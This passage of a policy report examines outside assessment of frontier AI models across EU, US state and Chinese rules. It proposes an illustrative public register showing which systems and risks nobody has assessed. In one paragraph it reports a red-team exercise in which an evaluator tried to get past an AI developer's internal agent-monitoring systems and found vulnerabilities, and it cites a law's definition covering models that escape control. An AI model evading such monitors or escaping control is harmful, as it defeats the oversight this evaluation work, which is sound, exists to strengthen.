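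Under 2024 guidance from a national standards committee, the company doing the assessment keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 of them and checks that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. It also uses a second set of questions to check that the model refuses requests it should refuse. The questions are mostly about forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, with much less about hacking or weapons.

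A Chinese company may run this assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Officials then review the application and can test the service, so the process is partly an outside assessment by the state. The authorities publish the names of registered services but not their test results. Readers can therefore learn that a chatbot passed, but not how well it did or whether anyone checked for the dangers that worry Western testers.

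### Developers outside every duty

Four hypothetical developers show how companies can fall outside the two strongest Western commitments, the EU code's evaluations and the Illinois audits. One of them, Tarn, trains good models cheaply.

| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Last year's revenue | Outside evaluation under the EU code | Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
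| Northlake, which signed the code | 5 × 10^26 | $30 billion | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes |
| Eastmere, which refused to sign | 2 × 10^26 | $8 billion | No | Yes |
| Quill, which has not signed | 3 × 10^26 | $40 million | No | No |
| Tarn, which has not signed | 3 × 10^24 | $2 billion | No | No |

Quill trained a larger model than Eastmere, but its revenue is too low for an audit to be required. Illinois still requires Quill to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither requirement applies to Tarn, because it used too little computing power in training.

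Real developers resemble Tarn. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 says that the model uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute multiplies these numbers together and then by six:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24

That is less than a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. With further training, this model became Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI ranked first among Chinese models. Kimi K2 Thinking was also below both thresholds, unless the extra training used more than twice as much compute as the original. Newer models may exceed the thresholds, but better training methods also let developers achieve more with the same computing power.

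Refusing to sign has different consequences in different places. Meta signed the American accord but not the European code, while Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai signed neither. Illinois could in principle require audits of a Chinese company that met both thresholds, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property there.

Most companies that build products on other developers' models also fall outside these requirements. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A firm that only gives Heron new instructions and tools would be far below that threshold.

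These laws also exclude many harms, even at the companies they cover. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious acts by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. If Heron gave dangerous medical advice to 60 patients in separate conversations, the Illinois auditor would not have to investigate.

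### Should smaller developers be exempt?

One argument for exempting small developers is that an audit would cost them a larger share of their revenue. A $2.5 million audit would take 0.5% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million, but 12.5% for one that earns $20 million. The smaller company might stop training its own models, which would leave the market to companies that can afford auditors. Most small developers also work well behind the frontier, and examining all of them would leave auditors less time for the few companies whose models are most likely to cause a catastrophe.

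Revenue is also easy to check because accountants already measure it. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the rules by moving its models into a small subsidiary. A test based on dangerous abilities would be more relevant, but applying it would require assessing models before knowing which ones needed an assessment.

The argument against the revenue test is that a model's danger does not depend on how much its developer sells. Quill, for example, could overtake Northlake without meeting the test. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind rapid growth. Suppose a company starts in January 2028, releases a frontier model in March and earns $5 billion by December. It first counts as large on 1 January 2029, and its duty to hire an auditor begins 90 days later, on 1 April, when the public has already been using the model for a year.

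Keeping costs low is a good reason to require less of small developers, but not to exempt a company with a frontier model. At the same rate of pay, a three-week examination by two specialists would cost about $70,000, or 0.35% of revenue for the developer that earns $20 million. A state could require this examination of every company above the compute threshold, fund it with a levy on the largest ones, and reserve full audits for companies with high revenue or worrying results. This rule would cover Quill but still miss Tarn, so regulators would also need the power to add a developer based on its models' capabilities, as the Commission already can in Europe.

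### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | Outside assessment | What becomes public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Not required, though the Commission can run its own evaluations | No evaluation results by default | In force |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed | Promised, with exceptions for similarly safe models and failed searches | Summaries, where necessary for managing systemic risk | In use, voluntary |
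| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure only | Frameworks, risk summaries and the extent of outside involvement | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No audit required | Frameworks and information about models | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Annual compliance audit for large developers | Audit summary and redacted report | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
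| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | Voluntary for developers | Criteria for designation | Signed; criteria due 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit | No duty for developers | Register of auditors | Signed; register due 1 December 2027, compulsory from 2029 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Promised, with no set method | No duty to publish results | Signed, voluntary |
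| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Developers of the most advanced models | Would introduce audits or government evaluations | Depends on the final text | Not law |
| China's Interim Measures | Public services that could influence opinion | Self-assessment allowed, followed by official review | Names of registered services, not results | In force |

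## How could tiered disclosure show what remains unassessed?

Tiered disclosure could show what remains unassessed if somebody first listed the systems and risks that outsiders might examine, then published the assessment status of each, including those nobody has assessed. Researchers have already proposed most of what this requires, including ways to report assessments, register models and share sensitive findings, but their proposals mostly deal with assessed models or with registries that the public cannot read.

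### Two meanings of "tier"

A tier can describe how deeply an assessor looked or who may read the result. A team might spend six months auditing Northlake and send its report only to a regulator, while a student might spend an afternoon testing Northlake's chatbot and post everything online. Anthropic's three access tiers for evaluators combine the two meanings, because an evaluator who moves up from the lowest tier gains both more access and more freedom to publish.

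In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sorting information by who receives it. Governments would receive all of it, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Independent experts and other developers would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute reports of their own to receive any, which gives them a reason to join. But Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that information about safeguards is hard to separate from information about capabilities, since a method for aligning a model can be both a safeguard and part of what makes the model capable. Their scheme also has no tier for the general public.

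*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, base how strong a safety claim can be on who can check the evidence. Authors would normally publish enough for anyone to rerun a safety test. If that would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material, and the authors would publish a summary and justify what they left out. If even a confidential review is impossible, the authors could still mention the result and explain why the evidence is secret, but they could not use the result to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

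Under that rule, if Northlake lets nobody see its biology tests, it can say that it ran them but cannot cite them as a reason to release Heron. However, the proposal covers only conference papers, and developers make many of their most important safety claims in system cards and risk reports.

### What the existing proposals leave out

#### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form to accompany an evaluation. The evaluators would state who they are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. They would also justify their choices and set out their assumptions and limitations.

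To see how much of this was already public, the researchers examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They scored each item 0 if a report omitted it, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Seven reports gave information about access or resources, and it was minimal in all seven. No report described what would make its findings out of date.

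A register could borrow this scoring's practice of giving credit for openly stated gaps. Under that scoring, evaluators could earn full marks for the item on review if they said that nobody had reviewed their work and explained why.

But evaluators write an audit card only when they have evaluated something. If no outsider tests Quill's model, there is no card, and nothing records that the test is missing. Staufer and colleagues also leave open who should be able to read the cards.

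#### Model registries

A registry of models avoids the first problem, because a model can have an entry before anyone has assessed it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments require developers to register every sufficiently powerful model before releasing it. Developers would report facts such as the model's size, training compute and security measures, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Those that failed to register could face a fine based on their turnover. Businesses would also have to check that any qualifying model they used was on the registry, so an unregistered model would lose customers.

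The public would still learn very little about independent assessment. Developers would submit the results of whatever evaluations they had run, but would not have to run any. The government would keep almost everything confidential, and the public could look up only whether a model was registered.

Some gaps could remain hidden even from the government. Developers register models before public release, so Osprey, which only Northlake's researchers use, might never need an entry. Developers could also register related models as a family and keep full information only on the most capable ones. That saves paperwork, but a smaller model such as Heron Mini may have weaker safeguards.

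California's planned register would not fill these gaps either, since it lists auditors.

#### Labels and summaries

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which would let readers compare the depth of different audits. But the scale starts at AAL-1, so a company that nobody has audited has no label. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of the quantity and quality of audits. This analysis would come closer to showing what remains unassessed if it also counted the companies and systems without audits.

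*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of public disclosure for assessments inside a company: no disclosure, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. It recommends a detailed report at least every three months, including any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. Evaluators would say whether any redactions affect their conclusions, and the developer would then publish its own plan for acting on the recommendations.

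Companies already give different readers different versions of some information. One Anthropic framework promised summaries to the public and evaluation results to government, staff, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stelling and colleagues scored it 90% for sharing evaluation results, though Anthropic has since replaced it. Such arrangements help people learn about assessments that have happened, but they provide no information about a system that no outsider has assessed.

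### An illustrative register

The register described here is an illustration with imaginary companies, assessors and dates. It builds on model registries, takes many of its details from audit cards, and bases its expiry dates on the proposal that audit findings should lapse when the conditions behind them change.

The organisation that keeps the register first lists each developer's systems, including important internal ones. It gives every system one row for each kind of risk, so the rows exist before anyone has assessed anything. It then assigns each row a status.

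| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| No assessment on record | The keeper has found no outside examination of this system for this risk |
| Public documents only | Outsiders have judged what the developer publishes about the risk |
| External testing | Outsiders have run tests on the system |
| Evidence review | Outsiders have checked whether the developer's evidence, including non-public material, supports its conclusion |
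| Audit | Outsiders have made a systematic examination against claims or standards and stated an assurance level |

The status describes the kind of examination, not its result, so a system that fails an audit would still have the status "audit". If a system has had both external testing and an evidence review, the keeper should list both.

Each row gives the system's version, the assessor, the access level, any ties, the date and the expiry date. When a finding expires, the status falls back to the best examination that is still current. A separate field explains any gap:

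- "Declined" means that the developer refused an assessment.
- "Exempt" means that no law or agreement required one and nobody asked for it.
- "No assessor available" means that the developer looked for a qualified assessor and failed to find one.
- "Result withheld" means that the assessment took place but the public cannot read the findings.
- "Expired" means that an earlier finding no longer applies.

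The keeper should choose the reason after hearing from the developer, because few companies would say they had declined. A hypothetical register for 1 October might look like this.

| Developer and system | Risk | Status | Assessor and access | Ties | Assessed; expires | Reason for gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northlake, Heron 3 chat product | Weapons | External testing | Biosecurity group; black-box, with filters on and off | Fee from Northlake | May; November | |
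| Northlake, Heron 3 chat product | Hacking | Public documents only | Rating organisation; published documents | None | July; next July | Expired (government test lapsed in August) |
| Northlake, Heron 3 chat product | Unintended actions | External testing | Nonprofit; gray-box | Free computing from Northlake | June; December | |
| Northlake, Osprey 1 (internal) | Weapons | No assessment on record | | | | Declined |
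| Northlake, Osprey 1 (internal) | Hacking | No assessment on record | | | | Declined |
| Northlake, Osprey 1 (internal) | Unintended actions | Evidence review | Nonprofit; outside-the-box | Free computing from Northlake | August; February | |
| Eastmere, Merlin 2 | Weapons | External testing | Consulting firm; black-box | Fee from Eastmere; resells its products | April; December | Result withheld |
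| Eastmere, Merlin 2 | Hacking | Public documents only | Rating organisation; published documents | None | July; next July | Declined |
| Eastmere, Merlin 2 | Unintended actions | Audit, AAL-1 | Audit firm; outside-the-box | Fee from Eastmere | September; March | |
| Quill, Wren 1 | Weapons | No assessment on record | | | | Exempt |
| Quill, Wren 1 | Hacking | No assessment on record | | | | No assessor available |
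| Quill, Wren 1 | Unintended actions | No assessment on record | | | | Exempt |

#### What a list of completed assessments would hide

Not counting the public rating, outsiders have completed six assessments in this example, four at Northlake and two at Eastmere. A reader who saw an accurate list of those six might well conclude that outsiders had covered the market fairly thoroughly.

The list would omit Quill, although Quill used more computing power to train its largest model than Eastmere did. It would include the government's hacking test of Heron, but that result has expired. None of the four systems has a current hacking assessment that goes beyond public documents. This is probably the most important fact in the register, and readers can find it only by looking at the rows that show no assessment.

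Two of the three developers (67%) have had at least one serious assessment, but only four of the 12 rows (33%) have a current finding from testing, review or audit that the public can read.

Giving the reason for each of the eight gaps, instead of the same blank label, helps readers see what could close it. Heron needs a new hacking test. Quill wanted one but found nobody to do it, so more money or more trained testers might help. Only a change in the rules would end Quill's exemptions. Customers could ask Northlake and Eastmere why they refused, and a regulator could ask to see the result that Eastmere is withholding.

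#### Who would see what

The register's table covers the depth of each assessment. The keeper would also have to decide who can read the material behind it.

| Reader | What the reader could see |
|---|---|
| The public | Every field in the register, and a summary of each published finding |
| Qualified outsiders, such as other assessors | Methods and detailed results, under rules on confidentiality |
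| Authorities and the company's board | The full report, including passages redacted elsewhere |

The status and the reason for a gap would normally be public even when the findings are not. For Eastmere's weapons test, this means publishing at least the bare statement that Charnock and colleagues list as their second degree of disclosure. The register could also adopt the condition that Vishwarupe and colleagues place on secrecy. Eastmere could then keep the result from the public, but it could not advertise the test as evidence that Merlin is safe unless qualified outsiders had seen the findings.

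Some real assessments would already fill most of a row. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past a subset of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues report. The keeper would need to name that subset, because the entry "Anthropic, monitoring" alone would suggest that METR had tested all of the monitoring systems. The keeper would also have to decide when the finding expires, which is difficult because Anthropic may have fixed the vulnerabilities or changed the monitoring since.

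### Does silence mean bad news?

Readers might not need a register if they could assume the worst about any company that says nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the classic arguments for this inference in 1981. They argued that a seller that can prove its product is good will do so, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has something to hide.

Suppose five developers know from their own tests how safe their models are, with scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each can prove its score at no cost by publishing an independent assessment, or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which, and they pay more for a model they expect to be safer.

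If everyone stays silent, customers expect the average score, which is 60, so the developer with 100 gains by publishing. The other four scores average 50, so the developer with 80 publishes too. The remaining three average 40, so the developer with 60 also publishes. That leaves 20 and 40, with an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes as well. Customers now know that the only silent developer has a score of 20, so it gains nothing by staying silent, even though nobody has forced it to disclose anything.

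#### Where the argument fails

The result changes if assessments are expensive. Suppose an assessment costs each developer the equivalent of 25 points. The developers with 100 and 80 still gain by publishing. The developer with 60 would be left with 60 − 25 = 35, which is less than the 40 that customers expect from the three silent developers, so it stays silent and customers underestimate it by 20 points. They also overestimate the developer with 20, because they group it with better developers. Small developers are more likely to be underestimated in this way, because they have less revenue to pay for an audit.

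The argument also fails if some readers pay no attention. Make the assessments free again, but suppose half the customers ignore silence and assume that any developer without a published score has the average of 60. If the developers with 20 and 40 stay silent, the attentive half expect 30, so customers as a whole expect

(60 + 30) / 2 = 45

The developer that scored 40 benefits from not disclosing its score, because customers would otherwise know it was only 40. The developer that scored 20 benefits much more, because customers treat it as more than twice as safe as it is.

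Customers also need to have heard of a developer, and to know that it could have published something, before they can think less of it for staying silent. The public may not know that Osprey exists, in which case Northlake loses no customers by refusing to let outsiders test it. The argument also works less well when a developer has never run a test, because such a developer has no bad result to hide, though its decision not to test may still be a reason for concern.

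A register would help most by listing the developers and systems that have no assessment. Recording the reasons for gaps would also let readers take costs into account, so they could judge a developer that refused a free test more harshly than one that could not find an assessor. A register could do less to make people notice the gaps, since they can ignore a blank entry as easily as a missing press release.

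#### How people read silence in an experiment

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. One player had private information and could either report it truthfully or withhold it. The other player had to respond without knowing what was withheld. Players tended to disclose favourable information and withhold the unfavourable. How much players withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and on average their expectations were accurate.

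The players on the receiving end were often too trusting of silence unless they received repeated feedback. This is worrying for AI safety, where feedback is scarce. Someone who uses an unassessed model for a year without trouble learns almost nothing about whether it could help build a weapon.

The experiment may understate the problem, because its players could see that the other person had said nothing, while the public often doesn't know which AI companies are silent. But a hospital's purchasing department may be more careful than a volunteer in a short game.

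Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) reported in an earlier version of their paper that people judged silence more accurately when told how often senders with each score disclosed it. The published abstract omits this claim, so publishing coverage figures may not be enough. A VoxEU article concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For a register, this probably means replacing blank cells with plain statements, such as "Northlake refused an outside test for this risk in June."

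Readers of ratings can mistake a company's silence for proof that it did nothing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators and gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, though they acknowledge that some companies may have kept their promises without publishing any. A register with separate fields for status and reason lets its compilers record that public evidence is lacking without guessing why.

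### Objections to a public register

#### Companies would game the labels

A developer could buy an afternoon of superficial testing to replace "no assessment on record" with "external testing". The access field would reveal some of this, and the keeper could set a minimum for each status, such as a number of working days. Many companies would then buy only the minimum, but 20 days of competent testing for every leading model would still be an improvement on the present situation.

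Companies could also claim that a result is too dangerous to publish when it is merely embarrassing. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect authors to misuse the tiers they propose like this, so they would let reviewers challenge the choice of tier. The confidential panel would also check whether the material was sensitive enough to need restriction. A register could likewise let an independent reviewer inspect a sample of withheld results. If the reviewer found nothing dangerous in Eastmere's weapons test, the keeper could change the reason from "result withheld" to "declined to publish".

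Rules about which models to include can also be gamed. Vishwarupe and colleagues would cover models above a compute threshold and any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous abilities. The second rule catches small but dangerous models, but it could also tempt authors not to report such tests. A register that creates its rows in advance avoids this temptation because a company that runs no test still has an empty row.

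#### Readers would treat "unassessed" as "unsafe"

Some readers would avoid Quill after seeing its three empty rows, even if Wren is a very safe model. Stating the reasons for the gaps would reduce this unfairness but not remove it. The keeper could also avoid red and green, which readers would take as verdicts, and let each developer add a short reply.

But part of the reaction would be justified, because a buyer choosing between two otherwise similar models has good reason to prefer the one that competent outsiders have examined. Suspicion is most reasonable when a developer has refused an assessment that would have been little burden, and least reasonable when no assessor was available.

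The opposite misreading may be just as harmful. McKernon and colleagues suggest giving registered models a stamp like the padlock that web browsers show for secure sites. The padlock shows that a connection is encrypted, but a fraudulent site can have one too. A customer might likewise take "registered" to mean "approved", although the government would have checked very little about the model's safety. The illustrative register should therefore have no single seal or overall score.

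#### Small developers would bear the cost

Reporting can itself be a burden. Staufer and colleagues warn that producing complete audit cards would take time from evaluators who are already short of it, especially in small organisations. McKernon and colleagues also want regulators to avoid overloading start-ups, and recommend that a registry collect only necessary information.

An entry in the register would be far cheaper than an assessment. The keeper could fill in most of Quill's three rows from public information, and Quill would need only to check them and explain the gaps. Quill would face a larger cost later if customers started to demand an assessment it could not afford. This is a good reason to pay for basic tests of small frontier developers through a levy or public fund, but a weaker reason to hide the gap, because Quill's customers face the same risk whether or not they know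 about it.

#### Details could help attackers

McKernon and colleagues warn that test results could show malicious people how to misuse a model, and that the locations of computers could help them plan sabotage. Other registries handle similar risks by separating basic facts from sensitive ones. The European Union publishes the classification and labelling of registered chemicals but keeps their full composition and manufacturing processes confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency restricts most of its database of nuclear material to authorised staff and member states.

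The illustrative register would show that a biosecurity group had tested Heron, without revealing the questions or the model's answers. But even an empty row could help an attacker. If Northlake's row for protection against theft were empty, a spy could see that nobody outside the company had checked its defences. The defences might still be strong, and a capable spy would probably investigate them anyway. For this kind of risk, the keeper could still publish a broad status for the whole company and delay the details until Northlake had time to fix any problems.

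The keeper should also avoid collecting every confidential report in one place. McKernon and colleagues point out that governments cannot always protect sensitive data, citing the 2015 hack in which 22.1 million records were taken from the American government's personnel office. The keeper could instead record in the register who holds each full report, and leave the report with that holder.

#### Someone must maintain the list

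An out-of-date register could be worse than none, because readers would trust entries that no longer apply. The work looks manageable, though. If 25 developers each had five systems, and the keeper tracked five risks for each system, the register would have

25 × 5 × 5 = 625 rows

Checking every row twice a year, at two hours per check, would take 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Handling disputes with companies and reviewing withheld results would add to this, but the total cost would still be small compared with that of the assessments.

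Deciding who should do the work is harder. McKernon and colleagues prefer a government agency with little outsourcing, partly so that officials gain technical expertise. An agency could require developers to disclose internal systems and could punish false entries. But it would have less power over foreign companies, and it might be reluctant to publish embarrassing facts about a domestic champion. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise one another's registrations, so that developers would not have to report the same facts several times.

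A nonprofit could start sooner and include developers from every country. It could begin with public ratings, system cards and published test reports. Companies might refuse to answer its questions, and it could not find models like Osprey on its own. But it could still give every developer a row for internal systems and enter "unknown, company did not answer" until a government with the power to demand the information supplied it.
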